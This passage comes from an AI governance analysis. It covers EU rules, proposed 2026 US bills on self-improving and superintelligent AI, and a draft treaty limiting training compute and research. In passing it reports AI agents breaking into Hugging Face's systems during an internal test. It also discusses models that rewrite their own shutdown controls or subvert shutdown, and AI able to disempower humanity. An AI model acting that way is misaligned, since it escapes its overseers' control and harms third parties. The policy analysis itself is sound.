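The European Union has turned part of this system into law. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to health, safety or society. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025), which independent experts drafted, gives providers one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

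The code's signatories must define in advance what level of risk they will accept, usually as measurable tiers of capability, and allow a safety margin. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they don't, or can foresee that they soon won't, they must add safeguards or restrict the model and then assess it again. The risks that every signatory must assess include loss of human control. The code has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, so as written it is stricter than Anthropic's current policy.

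The provider still sets the acceptable level of risk and judges whether the model meets it. It must normally involve independent outside evaluators and send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers make a false statement riskier for the company, although they mostly apply after it has decided to go ahead.

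The Act also contains exemptions that matter for self-improvement. It does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The code is meant to ensure assessment throughout a model's life, and the Commission expects this for models that a company intends to sell in Europe. But a company that keeps its best research model to itself and uses it only to build successors could argue that this model never reached the market and that the duties begin with a successor it sells. A regulator could reply that the internal model was essential to the product. Until someone tests that argument, it is unclear how far the Act covers the experiment of building a successor.

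### The developer as judge

The best argument for letting companies judge themselves is that they know the most about their own models. Their staff can inspect the training data, run a model without its safeguards and notice odd behaviour months before release. Companies can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, while NIH took two and a half years to substantially relax the 1976 guidelines for the first time. Several of Anthropic's changes strengthened oversight. In April 2026, for example, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.

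But knowledge doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Suppose a company receives the whole benefit of its experiments but would bear only a thousandth of the harm. In the first break-even example, the miss rate acceptable to the company would rise from 1 in 13,500 to about 1 in 13.5. Its staff could be honest about the evidence and still approve experiments that the public should refuse.

Competition can improve standards as well as weaken them. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, other companies become more interested in adopting it. Embedded evaluators seem to have spread this way. Alberto records in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI committed to them soon after Anthropic did. A company that hosts evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time, but one that stops a training run could lose the lead, and all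 three companies reserved some freedom to take their rivals' conduct into account.

Government officials would also have to rely on the weak science of assessing AI risk. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable until that science improves, but he would still give the government power to block both releases and internal training, because he doesn't trust companies to weigh their own risks and benefits in the public interest. Anthropic takes a similar view in its own policy, where it recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

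## The 2026 United States bills on self-improving and superintelligent AI

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed several ways to take the final decision on dangerous AI development away from AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving models until a federal agency approves them. Senator Adam Schiff would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a bipartisan House group would place government evaluators inside the companies. None of these proposals is law.

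Sanders and Casar briefly summarize their plan in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Khanna gave CNBC a summary of his Human Control Over AI Act, which Stan (2026) describes in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act with Schiff's bill.

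| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Models that recursively self-improve, or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls | Advanced AI models | Frontier AI models |
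| Trigger | Developing or deploying such a system; during the pause, any advanced AI development | A model doing any of these things on its own; training or deploying a frontier model also needs a licence | Release | Deployment, including inside the company |
| Exit condition | None for superintelligence; the pause ends when a new agency has rules and a review process | Federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity | The model wins approval | The model meets government safety standards |
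| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system | The government can block the model | Civil penalties, liability for a model's unintended actions against others, and power to block the model |
| Status | Announced 3 September | Announced 28 September | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

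Khanna's bill would forbid a company's successor experiment until the agency approved it. The Sanders-Casar pause would also stop the experiment, but what happened after the pause would depend on the new agency's rules and on whether the successor might be superintelligent. If Schiff's bill requires approval only for release, the company could run the experiment and use the successor internally to build another.

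The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require the company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Such research would be legal until CAISI banned it.

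The Sanders-Casar pause would end when an agency has written rules, whether or not anyone has shown that advanced AI is safe. The 2014 pause on enhanced viruses had the same kind of end condition, and it lasted more than three years even though the department that had to write the policy already existed. Sanders and Casar would have to wait for a new cabinet-level agency. Khanna's ban would become a conditional permission once the safeguards existed, and a company would then have to persuade the agency to approve its particular activity. Without good evidence of control, his ban could last indefinitely.

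The penalties also differ. Sanders and Casar compare theirs with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down, relies on fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it listed its shares in November. A month of these fines would cost the company less than 0.05% of that value, so a company that expected a decisive lead might choose to pay.

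### Models already on sale

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Sanders-Casar summary sets a lower threshold, covering any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term that often means AI that can match people at most tasks. If he is right, Astra probably meets the summary's definition. The bill would then permanently ban a product that people already use, and the new agency would have to supervise its destruction.

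OpenAI's own research figures give some reason to doubt that Astra-era models match people so broadly. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. But these are specialist tasks that most adults could not do. The summary does not specify whether a model has to match an average person or an expert, or how many kinds of task count as a broad range.

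The sponsors have also described the ban in other ways. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence" and to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Under the summary, the agency would instead supervise the removal of those abilities. On X, Sanders described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human" that can operate beyond human control. His description on X probably fits no product now on sale, while the summary's might fit several.

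Sanders objects to companies making their products "even more advanced", which suggests that he mainly wants to stop future systems. The bill could make this clear by specifying the tasks, the people a model is compared with and the margin by which it must beat them. A developer could train a model to score just below an exact limit. But a criminal law with a 20-year sentence needs some precision, since US courts can strike down a law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids.

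The other half of the definition covers AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". This half is closer to what the sponsors fear, and it avoids comparing AI with people. But nobody can safely test a model for this ability, for the reasons Michael Cohen gave about long-term planning agents. In practice, a regulator would have to rely on something measurable, such as the computing power used in training.

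### Where self-improvement begins

The part of Khanna's ban that covers a model rewriting its own shutdown controls looks fairly easy to apply, because computer logs may show the change. Recursive self-improvement is harder to identify because AI already does much of the work of building AI. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can autonomously train a more powerful successor. A company could automate nearly all its research without reaching that point.

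OpenAI's 46% was double its figure for March. By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October that although AI wrote most of its production code, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Yet in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, by which he meant AI that helps to build its successors, The News International reported. Khanna's bill would ban what Google DeepMind already does if the term has that meaning, but it might ban nothing yet under the narrower one.

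A law could set a limit on the share of research that AI does without people. Suppose that people's time is the only thing holding research back, and that AI does a share *s* of the work instantly. Research then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Automating half the work doubles the speed of research, automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Real gains would be smaller, because experiments also need time and computing power. But most of the acceleration could still come as automation nears 100%, when small errors in measurement matter most. If a regulator set the limit at 90% and its estimates could be off by 5 percentage points either way, it might allow anything from a 7-fold to a 20-fold acceleration. Keeping one employee to sign off on the work would also remain a loophole.

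The SAFE AI Act handles this better than a simple ban on self-improvement, because CAISI could specify how much oversight counts as meaningful. For example, it might require a person to review every change to a training method and limit how many changes one person may review per day. CAISI could also restrict capability growth directly, however the company achieved it.

California's government has also proposed a measure that, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, would let the state cap how much computing power a company may devote to having AI do AI research. An inspector can measure computing power more easily than autonomy, and nobody has to decide when a system becomes self-improving. The company would still have to separate AI research from ordinary programming, and could dispute where the line falls. Better algorithms would also get more research out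 of the same computing power, so the state would probably have to lower the cap over time. Even so, a cap gives a company a much clearer idea of what is illegal than the word "self-improving" does.

Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan want the government to collect better measurements before it sets limits. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, explains that their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems develop later models. Federal evaluators could ask companies that have testing agreements with the government for figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work AI completes without human review. The bill would not stop any experiment, but a regulator would need figures like these to set a sensible limit under any of the other bills.

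Because of its definitions, the AI Kill Switch Act's rules on incidents would probably not cover the breach that prompted the bill. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. It counts only incidents that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

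### Licences, research and free speech

US law makes it easier to require a licence for an AI product than to forbid people to publish AI research. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms that researchers write to train models, because engineers read and discuss them. It probably does not protect a model's weights, the huge set of numbers that training produces, because they instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas to other people.

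The distinction comes partly from a dispute over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish and teach an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, but the US government treated such software as a weapon and required a licence. A federal district court agreed that the licensing rule restricted his speech. An appeals court later distinguished code that people read from object code, which only instructs a computer. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and other courts have found that code can be partly speech and partly a working tool, so the law remains unsettled.

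Mark and Scher compare a model with a skyscraper. An architect's plans communicate ideas to engineers and builders, but the building's lifts and fire exits must still meet safety rules. A critic could reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so its working parts are harder for a regulator to separate from its expressive ones. Mark and Scher accept that people have free speech rights in what they write with a model, but they still expect a licensing scheme to survive because its procedures protect a company's rights.

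Classifying research, or making it secret by law, would face a much harder legal test. A government order that stops someone from publishing is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A paper that made it somewhat easier to build a dangerous system several years later might not meet that test.

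The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent, since it restricts nuclear weapons information even when private researchers produce it. But Mark and Scher found few court decisions on whether such secrecy is constitutional, partly because a trial can expose the secrets that the government wants to protect. Scientists can also keep secrets voluntarily, which raises no First Amendment problem. In 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, used heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

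The four AI bills mainly regulate building and using systems, and a ban on running a training experiment is easier to defend in court than a ban on describing one. Schiff's requirement for approval before release looks legally safest because it most resembles the licensing of drugs or aircraft. The Sanders-Casar ban on "developing" superintelligence is riskier. If prosecutors applied "developing" to a professor who published a better training algorithm, the case would raise the same objection as classification, and courts protect academic work especially strongly.

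The government avoided much of this difficulty in its 2026 ban on dangerous virus experiments by refusing to fund them. Congress cannot do the same with frontier AI because the companies fund their own research.

### Statements by scientists, governments and campaigners

People inside the industry asked for government action before most of these bills appeared. The more than 1,300 AI company employees who signed the July statement included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Two days later President Trump dismissed the idea and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

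Later that month, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed an accord. It left room for future regulation but relied mostly on voluntary measures, such as hiring internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Schiff told a conference in October that such promises would not hold because of the profit motive and competitive pressure, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

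On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and at least 17 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate. They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, for mandatory independent evaluations, and for states to keep the right to pass stronger laws. They did not ask for a ban, and the SAFE AI Act would meet most of their requests.

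Others wanted direct limits on self-improvement. In September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to limit it immediately, until researchers had made it safe. At the end of the month, a group of heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel welcomed the leaders' recognition that companies could not manage the risks alone, but thought governments should also press companies to limit self-improvement, as Türk had asked. He warned governments not to shield AI companies from liability in exchange for oversight.

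Bengio's call to ban fully autonomous self-improvement and Türk's request are both close to Khanna's bill. Khanna consulted nonprofits on the bill, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and did not base it on AI executives' requests.

### Evasion, China, lost benefits and incumbents

A company could try to escape a ban by moving abroad. Wiblin argues that if dangerous self-improvement is only months away, companies could not move all their researchers out of California in time, let alone out of the country. He adds that a state can, within limits, regulate companies based elsewhere that do business there. Moving would become more practical if the ban lasted for years. A company that stayed could continue in secret, but Khanna would place independent auditors in every frontier lab to report directly to the new agency. In the break-even model, the auditors should lower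 *e*, the share of dangerous experiments that happen despite the ban, but they would do little about developers the agency doesn't know about.

China is a harder problem. Amodei opposes a pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Khanna, Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. But their bans would apply in the United States whether or not China agreed, and chips can get past export controls. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

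Supporters of a ban can answer that a lead is worth little if the leader cannot control what it builds. That is a good reason for an American company not to run a dangerous experiment first, but it does not make a Chinese experiment safer. The case for a ban in one country therefore depends on how much time the ban would gain before other countries caught up, and what people would do with that time.

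The bills would also give up very different amounts of benefit. Schiff's bill would let a company sell any model that won approval, and Khanna's would leave room for research that people direct, if the agency drew the line narrowly. The Sanders-Casar ban would give up whatever superintelligence could do that weaker AI could not, such as speeding up medical research. Under the summary's broad definition, it might also give up some benefits people already get. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar replying to Amodei that the law must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". The expected benefits of an uncontrollable system are a poor reason to build it, but the summary's test of matching human performance would also cover systems that people could control.

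A ban with an exit condition would stop the same experiments today and still allow for better evidence later. In practice, a permanent ban is less different than it sounds, because Congress can repeal any law it passes. But repeal would require those who want superintelligence to win a new vote, while Khanna's bill would require a company only to convince an agency, which it may be able to do with much less public attention.

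Licensing may also protect the companies that already lead, because OpenAI or Google can afford lawyers, resident auditors and long safety reports more easily than a new competitor can. Lawmakers have tried to limit this effect. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill on audits, based its requirements on a company's revenue and resources, and the Kill Switch Act exempts systems below its cost and revenue limits. But a small company with an efficient training method might build something dangerous and still be exempt.

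Khanna's bill would require even the largest companies to buy extensive liability cover before releasing a model. If insurers were as unwilling to cover an AI catastrophe as reinsurers were to cover a severe pandemic, this requirement would effectively ban the release of any model, even one the agency had approved.

### The votes and the timetable

Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate according to Lau and colleagues, but Trump could veto a bill. If every member voted, an override would require 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if all the Democrats agreed, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy.

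She wants companies to "show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Such a standard may attract more Republicans than a ban would, but it would take effect slowly. Although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues report that some people expect AI to be able to train its own successors as early as summer 2027.

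California may act sooner. Its legislature returns on 7 December, and both the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, support stronger rules. A president cannot veto a state law, but Wiblin thinks companies or the federal government might challenge one in court.

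## A proposed treaty that would forbid research toward superintelligence

None of the US bills could stop a developer in another country. In October 2025, about a year before most of them, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, without limiting it to any country. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 people backed the statement at its launch on 22 October, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, and by July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures.

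The statement does not specify who would decide whether these conditions have been met. No rule sets which scientists count toward a consensus or how many must agree, and many of the people who know most about advanced AI either work for companies that want to build superintelligence or have publicly opposed building it. Scientists would also have to agree that developers will proceed safely, which depends on how companies and governments behave as well as on what researchers know.

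Public support is easier to measure, but someone must choose which public to ask and how much support is enough. The institute polled only people in the United States, and 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, according to its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). If those answers are sincere, public support might follow scientific agreement fairly soon, at least in the United States.

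Stuart Russell, who had helped propose the ban on long-term planning agents, signed the statement but said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. But even a company with excellent safety measures would have to wait until scientists and the public approved of superintelligence in general, so the statement is a moratorium with demanding conditions for lifting it.

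### Limits on training and chips

A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out what such a ban might look like as a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of superintelligence.

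The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, and the same is true of the similar wording in the Sanders-Casar bill. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors then need to know how large a training run was and which methods it used, but not what the finished model could do.

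| Training run, in arithmetic operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Forbidden |

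The treaty's upper limit on the computing used to train a model is low. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

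So that governments could find the chips and enforce the limits, owners would have to declare, within 120 days, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

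Inspectors would check that nobody was secretly training a new model at the declared sites. They could use cameras, measure power consumption or rerun a sample of the work. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

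A council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. It could order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But because the council needs consensus, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, or on whistleblowers, whom the treaty would protect and offer asylum.

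A country that found credible evidence of a forbidden project could respond with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes. A country could leave the treaty after a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

### Why a computing limit needs a research ban

A model's capability depends on how much computing power its training uses and how efficiently the training method uses that power. If a treaty limited only computing power, developers could still make more capable models by improving the method.

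*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models from different years. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives the result that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If that continued for three years, the gain would be

$$6 \times 6 \times 6 = 216$$

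The same amount of training compute would then achieve what took 216 times as much at the start. If the treaty's computing limits had taken effect in 2026 without any restrictions on research or methods, then by 2029 a training run at the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could produce a model as capable as one that took about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than half that much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. The limits alone would therefore not have held AI at its 2026 level.

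The lower limit would fail too. The smallest forbidden run is only 100 times as large as the largest run that needs no approval, so once efficiency had improved 100-fold, anyone could achieve what the treaty originally banned without needing permission. How soon that happens depends on the rate of progress, and estimates of that rate vary widely. Scher and colleagues used an older figure of 3 times a year. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for developers matching a capability someone else has already reached.

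| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after three years | Time until an unapproved run matches one that was originally forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 216 | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 4,096 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 216,000 | 1.1 years |

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities, though compute might still be the most important resource for research. Few outsiders have seen the data behind this judgement. McCandlish said the same day that a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations could therefore miss some powerful models, and that Anthropic now favours 10<sup>25</sup>. At a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, that reduction would offset only about 15 months of progress.

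The figure of 216 may be too high for a world with a computing limit. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements to algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. A limit on training would therefore make some discoveries less useful. It would also make discoveries rarer, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

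Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. By this formula, cutting research compute by 90% would slow progress to about 35% of its previous speed. A sixfold yearly gain would fall to about 1.9-fold, and the three-year gain would fall from 216-fold to about 7-fold. The treaty's computing limits might therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially even without a ban on research.

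However, a single discovery can have that large an effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2. They also worry about different kinds of AI that might need far less computing from the start. A formula based on average progress gives little protection against either, and the treaty is meant to last for decades, which would leave a lot of time for someone to make such a discovery.

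Another approach would be to limit what training produces. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Loss improves with more computing or better algorithms, so a limit on it would cover both. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

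### What researchers could no longer do

The treaty would restrict research that substantially improves the training of general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the computing it needs. It would also restrict the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and methods of spreading training over many small sites, which would make chips harder to monitor. A technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled activities, and countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

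Much AI work would remain legal. People could run existing chatbots and look for better ways to prompt them. Researchers could build AI for diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate, as long as the work didn't advance AI's general abilities.

That condition could be hard to apply. A chemist might find a faster way to train a model that designs drugs, and the same method might work on a chatbot. The technical body could rule on such cases and revise the boundary. If it saw a security risk, its director could change the boundary immediately for 30 days, so a legal project could be forbidden the next day. In the United States, a ban on teaching and publishing would also be the part of the treaty most open to a free speech challenge.

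Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They admit that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the US lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they consider even a 10% chance of that unacceptable.

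### Watching the researchers

Research is much harder to monitor than chips, so governments would also have to keep track of researchers. US and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organisations whose work is close to what the treaty forbids. A researcher's own government could have someone present at the interviews. Inspectors would also examine the code for medium-sized training runs, where a method that isn't on the approved list could reveal forbidden research.

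Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. That is few enough people to interview. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and at least several million know the basics of AI. The plan works better if major advances continue to come from a small group of experts with many chips than if they come from an unknown student with a new idea.

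Some of the experts would need new jobs. As a precedent, the draft cites a centre set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so that they would not sell their skills to other countries.

Auditors would also learn the secrets they were supposed to keep from spreading. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. US and Chinese companies would have even more reason to worry about auditors from each other's countries.

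### Acting before a dangerous model exists

Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if governments wait for clearer evidence of danger before accepting its restrictions, they might no longer be able to stop. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do enormous harm itself, greatly help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that automates AI research could therefore qualify even if it never harmed anyone directly.

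Such a model would be hard to get rid of. Training makes many copies across many chips, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government could delete every copy it knew about and still be unable to prove to a rival that none remained. Stopping people from running a model is also harder than stopping them from training one, because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips while a few are enough to run it.

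Barnett adds that nobody knows where the point of no return is. Researchers can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or reliably measure whether a model could start a dangerous chain of successors. As with mirror life, a ban is easiest to enforce before the dangerous technology exists, but nobody can be sure how close dangerous AI is.

This argument supports preparation more strongly than an immediate halt. Barnett recommends that governments begin by tracking chips, keeping chip-making in a few countries and developing ways to monitor data centres. These measures would be relatively cheap, and they would be useful even if no government adopted the treaty.

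The draft treaty may already need stricter rules. Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft would let people keep running existing models because those models didn't seem capable enough to help much with building superintelligence. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete many research tasks unaided. Governments that signed the treaty now might have to monitor how people use existing models, which would be more intrusive and would cover many more computers. Interviews with human researchers would also reveal less if AI did the research.

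### Secret projects and a lead over China

A government could sign the treaty and continue the research in secret. A large project would need chips, electricity and well-known researchers, and other countries would probably notice some of these. Military sites would be harder to monitor. Barnett notes that even a government with nothing to hide may refuse to let a rival inspect them, and the rival may then suspect it of secret research. START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, provided for intrusive inspections despite deep distrust, though missiles are easier to count than algorithms.

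Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might abandon the treaty and race to finish first if they came to believe that a secret project was close to success. Verification therefore has to convince each side that the other is obeying, as well as detect cheating.

The treaty's proponents argue that a halt must be global because, if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* agrees that China is about six or seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, and so might not need an agreement first. This is a good reply to people who say nothing is possible without China, but it concerns a slowdown, and a 14-month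 lead would not survive a halt that lasted decades.

### Safety research and surveillance

A long halt could also prevent researchers from studying the models they most need to understand. Anthropic has argued that a company that pauses alone cannot do safety research on the best models. A treaty would avoid that problem because nobody else would have better models, and researchers could spend years studying existing ones. The limit on further training would still stop some large experiments, and a method that makes a model more obedient might also make it more capable and so count as restricted research. The technical body could exempt safety tests, but it would need to decide which experiments qualified.

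AI companies hope to use more advanced AI to automate safety research. If that works, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that the first such systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too poorly controlled for anyone to trust their answers. That is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but it does not show that human researchers would succeed without such help, however long they had.

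Governments might also misuse powers to track researchers and chips. A state could call a political opponent's computer project forbidden research, or use interviews to steal commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and openness about how governments use them. They also argue that the present course is worse, because superintelligence could give a handful of people control over everyone else. That argument persuades only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon if nobody stops it. Others would see a definite loss of privacy to guard against something that may not happen.

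The power to use force raises a similar problem, because a country could attack first and publish its reasons afterwards. The council would then review whether the attack was necessary, but since it works by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

### How the ban could end

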